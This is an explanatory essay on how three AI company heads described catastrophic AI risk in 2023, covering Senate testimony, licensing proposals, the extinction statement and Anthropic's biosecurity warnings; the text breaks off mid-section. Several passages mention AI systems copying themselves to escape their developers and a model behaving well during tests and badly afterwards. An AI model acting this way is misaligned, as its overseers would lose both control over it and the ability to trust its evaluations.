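# How Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis described catastrophic AI risk in 2023, and how each was received

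## The three executives and what they agreed on in 2023

In 2023 Sam Altman led OpenAI, Dario Amodei led Anthropic and Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind, three of the leading companies in artificial intelligence (AI) research. All three warned in public that the technology their companies were building could one day cause a catastrophe, and asked governments to act. But they stressed different dangers and wanted different institutions. Altman suggested to the United States Senate that developers of the most powerful systems should need a licence. Amodei gave a rough probability that things would go wrong and warned senators about biological weapons. Hassabis argued that the world should treat AI as seriously as climate change.

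The subject was new to most of their listeners. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a household topic, on 30 November 2022. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley said the Senate could not have held such a session a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness", according to *Transcript*, a rush transcription (Hendrix, 2023).

### The companies and their money

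OpenAI was the best known of the three companies. Altman, who ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with the stated aim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability or better across most kinds of work, should benefit everyone. OpenAI followed ChatGPT with GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. Altman's written evidence for the May hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), described the company's unusual legal structure. A non-profit controlled the subsidiary that earned the money, a cap limited what investors and employees could take out of it, and the non-profit kept the rest.

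Microsoft supplied OpenAI with capital and supercomputers. In January OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft, which had already invested in 2019 and 2021. Microsoft gave no figure, according to DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023), but Fortune (2023) put the investment at $10 billion. Altman told the senators that Microsoft had no seat on the board and did not control OpenAI.

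Amodei, who had helped create the early language model GPT-2 at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI colleagues. He explained the break in an on-stage interview at a conference in July 2023, published as Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said his group had believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers put more computing power into them. They had also believed more strongly that computing power alone would not give a model its values, so safety research had to go alongside. Many early customers of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, were businesses. The company was a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a firm to a public purpose as well as to profit.

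Google was an early investor in Anthropic, taking a stake of about 10% for a reported $300 million. The deal became public in February 2023, though SiliconANGLE (2023) dated the purchase to the year before. Google joined a $450 million funding round in May, and Amazon agreed in the autumn to invest up to $4 billion. At the end of October, Google promised up to $2 billion more, including $500 million upfront (Hu, 2023, *Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI rival Anthropic*, Reuters).

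Google also owned Hassabis's company, DeepMind, outright, having bought it in 2014. Hassabis, a Londoner and child chess prodigy, helped create the video game *Theme Park* at 17, took degrees in computer science and cognitive neuroscience, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. The company became known for AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best player of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. On 20 April 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, merged DeepMind with Google's in-house Brain team, which The Next Web described as its internal rival, to form Google DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge.

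Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, presented the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind in the AI race. Hassabis's note to staff, which Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day, partly supports this. He promised to build AI "safely and responsibly" and also said they needed to work with "greater speed", forty days before he signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI.

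The three warnings were a little less independent than they might seem coming from three different companies. Amodei had worked at Altman's company, OpenAI, until a few years before, and Google owned Hassabis's company, DeepMind, and part of Amodei's, Anthropic. All three men were also raising or spending very large sums to build the systems they were warning about.

### From the Senate to Bletchley Park

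Their main statements fell within less than six months.

- 16 May: Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and proposed licensing and testing for models "above a threshold of capabilities".
- 22 May: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post about "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They proposed an international authority to inspect such projects.
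- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement on extinction. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed it.
- July: Amodei told the conference audience that there was "maybe 10% or 20%" risk of things going wrong. The transcript appeared on 26 September.
- 25 July: Amodei testified before the same subcommittee. Hendrix (2023), in a second *Transcript*, recorded his warning that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks.
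- 25 October: Hassabis made his comparison with climate change in an interview with The Guardian, which Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, wrote up as a news story.
- 27 October: Google DeepMind set out its safety policies for the coming British summit, on the dating in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents.
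- 1 and 2 November: The British government held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Allied codebreakers worked in the second world war. The agenda covered bioweapons, cyber-attacks and systems that escape human control. The Guardian had listed Hassabis and the chief executive of OpenAI among those due to attend.

The three men spoke in different settings, which matters for any comparison of their remarks. Altman and Amodei read prepared statements to legislators under oath. Hassabis testified at neither hearing, and his best-known remarks of the year reached the public through a journalist, who chose the questions and decided which answers to lead with.

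### The extinction statement

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement that called for the world to make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The statement was one sentence long and said little else. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the three together as chief executives of top AI laboratories, and the Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

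The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted their preamble, in which they said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that they wanted to open up discussion. Hassabis gave much the same reason in October, when he told The Guardian he had signed to lend "credibility to that being a reasonable thing to discuss". By signing, each executive publicly treated extinction as a serious possibility, which was a significant step for the head of an AI company, but a signature doesn't show how likely he thought it was or how soon he thought it could happen.

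Speakers in 2023 often did not distinguish existential risk from catastrophic risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, including extinction. An engineered epidemic that killed millions of people would be a catastrophe, but humanity could still recover from it. The statement concerned extinction, while much of what the three men said elsewhere that year concerned catastrophe in the wider sense.

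Beyond the sentence they signed, all three also agreed that the gravest danger lay in systems that did not exist yet. Altman and his co-writers judged the risks of current models to be "commensurate with other Internet technologies". Amodei said existential risks were "not happening today" but were real. Hassabis told The Guardian that current systems were not dangerous, but that the next few generations might be once they could plan and remember. This view was convenient for people with current products to sell, but anyone who thought that danger grows with capability would also hold it, and we cannot tell from the quotations alone which consideration weighed more.

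They also agreed that AI development should continue. OpenAI's leaders wrote that stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because costs were falling, more developers were joining, and only something like worldwide surveillance could enforce a halt. Amodei told the senators he would not have founded Anthropic unless he believed the benefits could outweigh the risks. In Milmo (2023), *Hope or horror?*, Hassabis said he was not in the pessimistic camp, "otherwise I wouldn't be working on it", and called his position a middle way.

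Among their proposals for the meantime, the three agreed most clearly on testing. In his written evidence, Altman called for companies to run internal and external tests on powerful models before releasing them, and to publish the results. Amodei wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests", some of them run by outsiders and by national security experts in government. Hassabis imagined 1,000 or even 10,000 tests, with a safety Kitemark (the British quality mark for products) for models that passed.

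### Framing, and the remedies on offer

People can agree about a danger and still describe it so differently that their audiences draw different conclusions. Communication scholars study this as framing. In the standard definition, from *Framing*, the political communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote that people frame a subject when they pick out certain aspects of it and make those "more salient", in order to promote a particular account of the matter. By salient he meant noticeable, meaningful or memorable.

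He wrote that frames have four functions, which are to define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American news. Journalists who used it picked out certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems. They traced the cause to communist rebels, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side. Not every text performs all four functions, and many sentences perform none.

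Entman drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show how strong the effect can be. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72 percent chose the certain option. The researchers then described the same options by the number of deaths, so that either 400 people would die for certain or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would. Only 22 percent then chose the certain option.

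He added two cautions that apply to the three executives. Frames work by omission as much as by emphasis, so what a speaker leaves out can also steer an audience. And a frame in a text may not influence its readers, because they bring their own ideas. A senator who already distrusted technology companies, for example, might hear a careful warning as a sales pitch. Anyone who wants to explain a man's reception by his framing has to address that possibility first.

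Entman's four functions also show how little the extinction statement committed its signatories to. The statement defines the problem as possible human extinction and makes a judgement by ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives the cause only as "AI", without specifying whether the danger lies in criminals misusing a model, a system slipping out of human control, or companies racing each other. It calls for reducing the risk but proposes no law or institution for doing so. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could therefore all sign it without giving up anything they believed about the cause or the remedy.

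The remedies they proposed elsewhere borrowed from existing institutions. The most familiar is licensing, under which a developer needs a government permit to build or release certain models, and the government can withdraw it. The rules could cover models that have certain listed capabilities (a capability threshold) or models trained with more than a set amount of computation (a compute threshold). Altman spoke of capabilities in his Senate testimony. In a post a week later, he and his colleagues allowed for either measure, and thought that tracking computation and energy use might make an international scheme workable.

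The other models were international. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a United Nations body that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear activities to help stop the spread of weapons. It dates from 1957, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments, but it has no inspectors and cannot make governments act on its findings. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does research that countries fund jointly. An IPCC for AI would therefore tell governments what scientists already know, a CERN for AI would do new research, and only a body like the IAEA would inspect companies' work against a standard. Hassabis hoped to see all three, starting with a body like the IPCC and "one day"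 reaching one like the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders started with the IAEA model, though they too expected to need it only "eventually".

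## OpenAI: license the most powerful systems and prepare for superintelligence

Altman first raised licensing at the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 in one sentence of his opening statement, as something the government "might consider". He gave a fuller proposal later that morning, when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Kennedy told them to assume, among other things, that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone.

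Altman proposed three measures, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Safety standards would take the form of specific tests that a model had to pass before release. Independent experts would audit models to check whether they met the standards, including their percentage scores on particular questions.

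He tied the tests to Kennedy's assumption about a berserk wing. They would be "dangerous capability evaluations", which check whether a model can do a specific harmful thing, and his example was a model that could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Altman reported in his written evidence that OpenAI had already tried something similar before releasing GPT-4, when it let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, make a preliminary check of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own.

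### What a licence would have meant

Senator Lindsey Graham compared the idea to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a regulator's permission, and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators dated 22 June, Altman (2023) compared AI licences to those in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He wrote that the government could require licence holders to assess a model's risks before releasing it and to adopt the best available security.

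Altman's written evidence for the hearing was milder than what he told Kennedy. In it he asked for "licensing or registration", with incentives for companies to comply. Licensing is the stronger measure because it lets a government refuse a model as well as know that it exists. By June he was asking for registration, disclosure and licensing together. He argued that disclosure would help officials see where the most advanced models were heading before writing the rules.

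Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and saw no need for a new agency. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud, so rules based on use would struggle to tell the cases apart. Altman's scheme avoids that problem by regulating the model itself. It has to do so to address the dangers he had in mind, because a model that can copy itself out of its developer's control is dangerous before anyone has decided how to use it.

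Senator Dick Durbin pointed out that an American agency would have no power over foreign developers. Altman conceded that calling for global rules "sounds naive" but said there was a precedent in the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because few companies made competitive graphics processors (the chips used to train large models) and Washington had power over those companies. The international part of his plan therefore depended on American control of the chip supply, and would weaken if other countries learned to make the chips themselves.

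The tests were the least developed part of Altman's proposal. After the hearing, Kennedy asked in writing for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman replied that OpenAI was constantly refining its process. He said it sometimes set a numerical target, such as the share of requests in a risky category that a model should refuse, and at other times judged more broadly whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point. He enclosed the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's published account of that model's risks and how the company had tried to reduce them.

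A regulator that adopted the proposal that summer would therefore have had no agreed tests to enforce. Altman had also asked for a process in which outside experts would write and update the standards, which could have supplied them. But the agency would have needed enough technical skill to decide what a safe model was, while the leading company was still partly deciding case by case. Altman later gave up the idea, and in May 2025 he told senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew (2025) reported.

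### Where to draw the line

Licensing only the most powerful models requires a way to identify them. Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how to do this, and Altman offered two methods, according to Hendrix's rush transcript.

Altman said the easiest option would be to set a compute threshold. This is simple because a developer knows before training roughly how much computation it will use, and an inspector can check the claim against the number of chips and the electricity bill. But computation only roughly tracks what a model can do. As researchers find more efficient algorithms, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable systems. Altman acknowledged that the number would have to change.

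Altman preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. It would catch a dangerous model however little its developer spent on training, but somebody would have to choose which abilities count and build a reliable test for each. It also creates a timing problem that Altman did not raise with Ossoff. His opening statement proposed licences for developing models as well as for releasing them, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a company applying for permission to train would have to forecast what the finished system could do.

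Altman's June answers contained a partial solution. He described the models he wanted to license as future ones "likely to prove more capable" than models already shown to be safe. This standard relies on a forecast and compares a new model with the safety record of older ones instead of with a fixed list. OpenAI used a similar process internally. It sent a model to a special safety board if the model was likely to be much more capable than anything it had already released, often because much more computation had gone into training it. Models similar to existing ones did not go to that board. The company used computation as an early warning of the capability it cared about, and a government could have done the same.

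When Ossoff pressed Altman to name some capabilities, he asked to reply later in writing but suggested two. One was helping to create new biological agents, a danger Amodei would warn the same subcommittee about in July. The other was persuading or manipulating people in ways that change their behaviour or beliefs.

The persuasion test is a problem for the rest of Altman's position. Earlier that morning Hawley had asked whether language models could sway voters, and Altman had called their ability to manipulate and persuade one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, then pointed to a paper, not yet peer reviewed, which found that opinionated language models changed their users' views. If that finding held up, chatbots already on the market arguably met the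 test.

Yet Altman told Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". She had brought up a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest, and he answered that a rule requiring labels on generated images would deal with that without a new agency. He wanted licensing as the field approached AGI, which he said might take a long time. His example was improvised, and it would be unfair to judge it as a draft law. But a capability threshold meant only for future systems can easily cover current ones once someone defines the capability in writing, and the firms selling those systems would then have good reason to dispute the wording.

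### "Governance of superintelligence"

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published their post about systems well beyond AGI. They thought it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The Decoder, a technology news site, dropped the hedge and reported that AI systems would do this in the next decade. The three men argued that a technology that might pose an existential risk needs rules before anything goes wrong, as did nuclear energy and perhaps synthetic biology. They offered three ideas.

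The first was coordination among the leading developers, partly for safety and partly to give society time to absorb the new systems. Governments could bring the existing efforts into one large new project, or the developers could agree, backed by a new international body, to limit how much the most advanced systems improved each year.

The suggestion of a yearly speed limit was surprising from the head of a leading AI company, especially as Altman had just argued against a pause. At the hearing, Hawley asked him about an open letter that called for a six-month halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman thought the letter framed the issue wrongly. He wanted audits, safety standards that a model must meet before training, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) rather than a "calendar clock pause". But he expected that developers would one day find something they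 did not understand and have to stop.

These positions can be compatible, since a speed limit, unlike a halt, still allows progress. But an annual limit is also tied to calendar time, and nobody could enforce one without a way to measure a year's improvement. The post proposed neither such a measure nor a maximum rate.

The second idea, the international inspectorate, was the post's main proposal. In the Senate, Altman had asked for an American licensing agency and mentioned the IAEA as evidence that global rules were possible, so The Decoder was only partly right to present the idea as a repeat of his call there. The post treated national rules as a step towards the international authority. Companies would first voluntarily do some of what the authority might one day require, and individual countries would then make those things compulsory.

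OpenAI's leaders wanted this authority to deal only with existential risk and to leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. The narrow scope makes practical sense because governments that would never agree about free speech might still agree on preventing human extinction. But the inspectors would have no say over jobs, election manipulation or privacy, the subjects that had taken up most of the hearing. On a strict reading, the authority could also ignore a model that helped to cause a catastrophic but not existential epidemic, although Altman had named new biological agents as a reason to require a licence.

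The third idea, covered in two sentences, was that humanity needs the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which the three men called an open research question. The whole plan depends on the answer, because inspectors can check that a company has followed a safety method only if one exists. The post included no plan for what to do if superintelligence arrived before anyone had found such a method.

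They also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, with each user having a good deal of control within those limits. They admitted that they did not know how to design a process for this and planned to experiment. Altman had also told Senator Cory Booker on 16 May that the values in these systems must come from society as a whole.

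### Why build it at all

The three men gave two reasons for building such a dangerous technology. First, they said it would lead to a much better world. They saw early signs in education, creative work and personal productivity, expected astonishing economic growth, and thought humanity would need far more help with its problems. Second, they claimed that stopping would be risky and close to impossible.

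Neither reason is enough to justify OpenAI building superintelligence. The benefits are a reason to have it at some point, but they would still be there if it arrived twenty years later and safer. If stopping really is difficult, somebody will build it, but that is a reason for OpenAI to do so only if the world is better off with a careful company in the lead, a premise the post left unstated.

Altman had come closer to stating it at the hearing, where he said that he and his colleagues had started the company because they feared what the industry might do to the world. He also defended releasing products early, while they were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect", because people and governments need time to learn what the technology does and which rules it needs. He thought that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once would go badly. This is a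 reasonable argument for releasing weak systems gradually, but it is much less useful for deciding how quickly to build strong ones, and a rival who disagreed about safety could use it just as well.

The claim that nobody can stop superintelligence is also in tension with the proposals for a speed limit and an inspectorate. If a halt would take something like worldwide surveillance, a limit on everybody's rate of progress would seem to need it too. OpenAI's leaders had a partial answer. They thought tracking computation and energy use might make inspection workable, and only a few developers could afford to work at the frontier. But if inspectors could monitor those few closely enough to enforce a speed limit, they could presumably enforce a halt as well.

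The best reply is that a permanent ban would get harder to enforce over time, because costs fall every year and more developers would be able to exceed any fixed limit. A limit that rises each year would give developers a reason to stay inside the agreement. The three men did not make this argument, and it supports slowing down more than it supports their conclusion that there is no alternative to building.

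### What the senators heard about the danger

In both May texts, OpenAI called for special rules above a threshold and cited the IAEA as a model, but its reasons for needing those rules differed greatly between the two.

Early in the hearing, its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

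Altman expected AI to have a significant effect on jobs, though one that was hard to predict, and to lead to better work in the end. He said people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and that it was good at tasks but not at whole jobs. The senator had interpreted Altman's remark about the continued existence of humanity as a remark about employment. Altman did not correct this, though the remark is hard to read that way.

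At the end of his answer about jobs, Marcus told Blumenthal that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, and that it was relevant to find out. Blumenthal let Altman respond, and Altman said his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He added that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong", but he didn't describe any particular way that might happen.

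Altman's written evidence does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence", and he does not use them in Hendrix's transcript of the hearing. In the written version he described language models as "large-scale statistical prediction machines", similar in function to the auto-complete on a phone. He told the story of a pool installer with dyslexia who used an AI tool to write his work emails and credited it with helping him win a $260,000 contract. The closest he came to discussing catastrophe was a promise to test future models for capabilities that could seriously destabilise public safety and national security. Six days after the hearing, he signed a post that based its whole argument on the possibility of existential risk.

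Much of this has an innocent explanation. The senators asked about elections, songwriters, local newspapers and children, and Altman answered their questions. When Kennedy raised the possibility of AI killing everyone, Altman proposed a test for whether models can copy themselves and escape, which is about as close as anybody came that day to discussing the loss of control of AI. Near the end he said that the hearing had dealt mostly with current risks, that this was appropriate, and that they should also talk about more capable systems, which were perhaps "not super far" away. Anyone who listened to the whole session could have worked out what he meant.

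The explanation doesn't account for the exchange with Blumenthal, who quoted Altman's view of the danger back to him, misread it, and asked him directly for his worst fear. Altman answered about employment. Another witness had to bring the conversation back to the subject, and even then Altman spoke only in general terms. He may have worried that talk of extinction would sound absurd in a Senate hearing, though nothing he said that day settles whether he did. The organisers of the extinction statement, which he signed two weeks later, said people found it hard to voice such concerns.

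Whatever the reason, Altman's vagueness hurt his proposal. A government does not need to license models to label fake pictures or help people who lose their jobs, as Hirono saw immediately. Licensing makes sense if a single model could do terrible damage before anyone had time to react. For most of the morning, Altman left that danger in the background and described only moderate problems, which did not justify so severe a remedy. The post stated the larger danger openly, but he published it on OpenAI's website after the hearing had ended.

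### The exemption for existing products

On 16 May Altman said the licensing scheme should not cover current models, and on 22 May he and his colleagues wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, would not have needed a licence.

The case for this starts with the cost of the lawyers and auditors a licence requires, which a company the size of OpenAI can afford and a start-up cannot. Applicants also have to wait months, and an open-source project may have no company to apply. Altman told Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that a burden only large firms could carry was one of the main dangers of regulation. Marcus agreed and named regulatory capture as another, in which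 the rules achieve little except to keep small competitors out. Exempting small developers partly addresses that worry.

OpenAI's leaders also warned that applying the same standards to much weaker technology would dilute the focus on the most dangerous systems. An agency that had to approve every chatbot would have little time to examine a model that could help someone make a weapon.

At the hearing, Altman also supported rules that would apply to current products without requiring a licence: labels for AI-generated content, independent checks of models' accuracy, a right for users to keep their data out of training, and clearer consumer protection law.

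Altman himself gave an argument against this when he acknowledged, in the same answer to Welch, that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model". A system's danger depends on how many people use it as well as on its capability, and Marcus proposed a test based on the number of users. He wanted a safety review, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines, before any company introduced a system to 100 million people, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. His rule would cover a popular chatbot that gave bad medical advice, even if its abilities were ordinary, but not a more powerful model while few people could use it.

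Marcus also gave an example of how a product can change after release. OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, and within weeks, he said, this led someone outside the company to build Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave such systems access to the internet and to source code. An inspector who tested the original model and found it below the threshold would have missed what other people could build with it.

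The exemption's safety depends a good deal on which threshold the government picks. Under a capability threshold, exempt models remain weak, provided the tests work. A compute threshold is easier to set, but it makes the exemption riskier because exempt models become more capable every year as training gets more efficient.

The exemption clearly suited OpenAI. Altman told Hawley that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, so a licensing law passed that week would not have affected it for a while. But once OpenAI began work on its next model, the law would have applied to it before almost anyone else, and a company that only wanted to protect itself could have asked for something much weaker.

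On balance, it was sensible to reserve licences for the strongest models. The post was less convincing when it said that society's likely ways of handling existing systems seemed appropriate, because most of the ordinary rules meant to cover products outside the licensing scheme were not yet law. At the hearing, Ossoff noted that the United States had no national privacy law, and Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media.

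## Anthropic: a probability of catastrophe and a warning about biological weapons

When Altman testified in May 2023, he only briefly mentioned the risk that AI could help people create biological agents. Amodei made that risk the focus of his testimony to the same subcommittee on 25 July and gave a timeframe for it.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. Short-term risks came from systems already on sale or nearly so, and included bias, factual errors, propaganda and breaches of privacy or copyright. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when Anthropic expected AI to be much better at science and engineering. People could then misuse it to cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology, and the balance of power between countries might shift. Long-term risks would come from systems that act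 in the world with little supervision and that developers might struggle to control. At the extreme, a powerful enough system could threaten humanity. Amodei called this existential risk, a term that Altman's written evidence did not use.

He had already used the same scheme on 10 July at Fortune's technology conference. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported that he advised people not to "freak out" about the existential risks, which he placed at the end of a long period of rapid progress. In the written testimony he admitted that some worries did not fit the scheme, such as jobs, which AI might affect differently in each period.

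Amodei used his few minutes at the hearing to discuss medium-term risks, which he said presented "an alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. The short-term risks were in the news every day, and Congress already had proposals for dealing with some of them. The long-term risks might sound like science fiction, he wrote, but were "at least potentially real". He considered them too abstract and distant for lawmakers to deal with, so he thought it might be best to work on nearer risks "that serve as practice for them".

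Working to prevent biological weapons made with AI might also help governments prevent a model from escaping its developer's control. To stop people making such weapons, a government needs staff who can test a model and a rule that keeps a failing model off the market. Once it has those, it can add a test of whether a model can escape, which Amodei also suggested. The security that stops a thief from copying a model should also make it harder for the model to copy itself.

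An examiner can test for misuse by asking a model for dangerous help and checking whether the help is any good. But a system with aims of its own might behave well during the test and badly afterwards, and experience with biology would not teach the examiner to spot that. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified beside Amodei, had spent most of the past decade on the problem of controlling such systems. He told the senators that nobody knows what objectives a language model has absorbed from its training. Anthropic was separately researching interpretability, which tries to find out why AI systems behave as they do, but Amodei claimed only that it might help with long-term risks "someday".

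### From chips to a date

Amodei reached the figure of two to three years by extrapolation. He wrote that the speed of progress was the most important thing to understand about AI, and that one could roughly measure a system's power by multiplying the number of chips that train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. Developers were using two to five times as many chips every year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

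He left the multiplication to his readers. A doubling every two years means growth of about 1.4 times a year (the square root of two), which gives these results:

| Factor | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 to 5 times | 4 to 25 times | 8 to 125 times |
| Speed of chips | 1.4 to 2 times | 2 to 4 times | 2.8 to 8 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
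| All three multiplied | about 6 to 20 times | 32 to 400 times | about 180 to 8,000 times |

Amodei called this progress predictable, but his highest estimate for two years out is more than twelve times his lowest. Most of the gap comes from the number of chips, which depends on how much companies decide to spend. His point was that AI advances quickly compared with the pace of legislation, and that holds even at his lowest figure. He told the senators to "skate to where the puck is going" and set policy for the technology of two or three years later. He was still making this argument in a 2026 essay, complaining that AI could be transformed in the years Congress can take to act.

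The table measures what goes into a model, and dangerous ability need not grow at the same rate. In an interview that year with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei tentatively suggested that a model learns the most common patterns in language early and rarer ones with each tenfold increase in scale. On that account, a 400-fold increase is only about two and a half such steps, so we should not expect a model 400 times as capable.

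He also said that researchers can forecast very accurately how well a larger model will predict the next word on average, but not nearly as well when it will learn a particular skill, such as adding or writing code. He compared this to the weather, which is predictable on average but not on a particular day. A skill can also seem to appear suddenly when it has been developing for some time. The probability that a model gives to the right answer to a sum may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand while it still gets the sum wrong, so a test that scores answers only as right or wrong won't show the improvement.

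Filling in the missing steps of a biological attack is a skill of this kind, so the growth figures cannot show that it is two or three years away. Models could acquire it sooner or much later, or they could master most of the steps and remain bad at an important one. Testers may get little warning, which is a good reason to test models often. Amodei called his forecast a "straightforward extrapolation", but by his own account of how models learn, it was much less certain than that.

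### Six months of biology

Amodei also based his argument on a six-month study in which Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts to find out whether language models could help people misuse biology. He wrote that certain steps in causing harm this way require specialised knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, and he told the senators that this difficulty helps keep people safe from attacks. Anthropic found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them in two to three years.

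Amodei's written and spoken warnings differed slightly. In writing, he said that without safeguards, more people would gain the "technical capability" to conduct a large attack. In his opening statement he dropped the condition and spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Someone with the technical capability still has to want to kill many people, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work without being caught or making a mistake. The senators heard the spoken version, which left out these obstacles.

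Outsiders could check almost none of this. Amodei described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail". He did not name the experts, list the steps, say how many tests they had run or report any scores. Nor did he compare people using a chatbot with people using only the internet, which is how one would measure biological uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from AI. Researchers attempted such comparisons later. He wrote that all the officials who had been briefed found the results disquieting, and he offered senators a private briefing. He also gave no results for earlier models, so although the testimony described a trend in computation, it did not show how AI's abilities in biology had changed.

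Most of the secrecy had a good reason, since a public list of the steps a chatbot can help with would be useful to the people Amodei feared. But it would also have hidden any weaknesses in the study, and Anthropic, which ran the study, was selling a model and presenting itself as the careful developer. The senators had good reason to take the warning seriously and ask government scientists to repeat the work, but not to treat the two-to-three-year timeline as a finding.

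In response to the results, Anthropic trained its models to be less likely to answer potentially harmful questions about biology and built systems to detect and disrupt users who broke its rules. It was also trying out a way for AI companies to tell each other about risks and fixes.

### Tests, and the possibility of slowing down

Amodei doubted that this would be enough, because a malicious group could build its own AI, steal a company's model or adapt an open-source one, which anyone can download and change. His first recommendation, securing the AI supply chain, addressed all three risks. Controls on chips and chipmaking machines would hinder anyone building a model from scratch, and strict cybersecurity standards for developers, including Anthropic, would make theft harder. He was vaguer about open-source models. He listed "uncontrolled release" among the ways a model could reach the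 wrong hands, but did not say whether the law should forbid it. The third witness, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, told the subcommittee that an immediate fix would be to stop releasing large pretrained models. Such a rule would also have suited Anthropic, which kept its models on its own servers.

His main proposal was that new models should have to pass safety tests during training and again before release. The tests would prioritise biological, cyber and radiological misuse, and could also cover bias, privacy, child safety and a model's ability to escape control. He compared powerful models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed or misused.

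Altman's licensing scheme would require a company to forecast a model's abilities before training it. Amodei's scheme also eases this problem, because the developer would test the model at regular checkpoints during training and fix any dangerous abilities before continuing. Unlike Altman, and unlike Bengio on the same panel, Amodei did not ask for licences. A model that failed the tests would stay off the market, but its developer would have no general permit for the government to revoke. Amodei was less clear than Altman about which models the rules should cover. He introduced the scheme as one for "new and more powerful models", but a few lines later suggested that Congress could make the tests compulsory "for all models".

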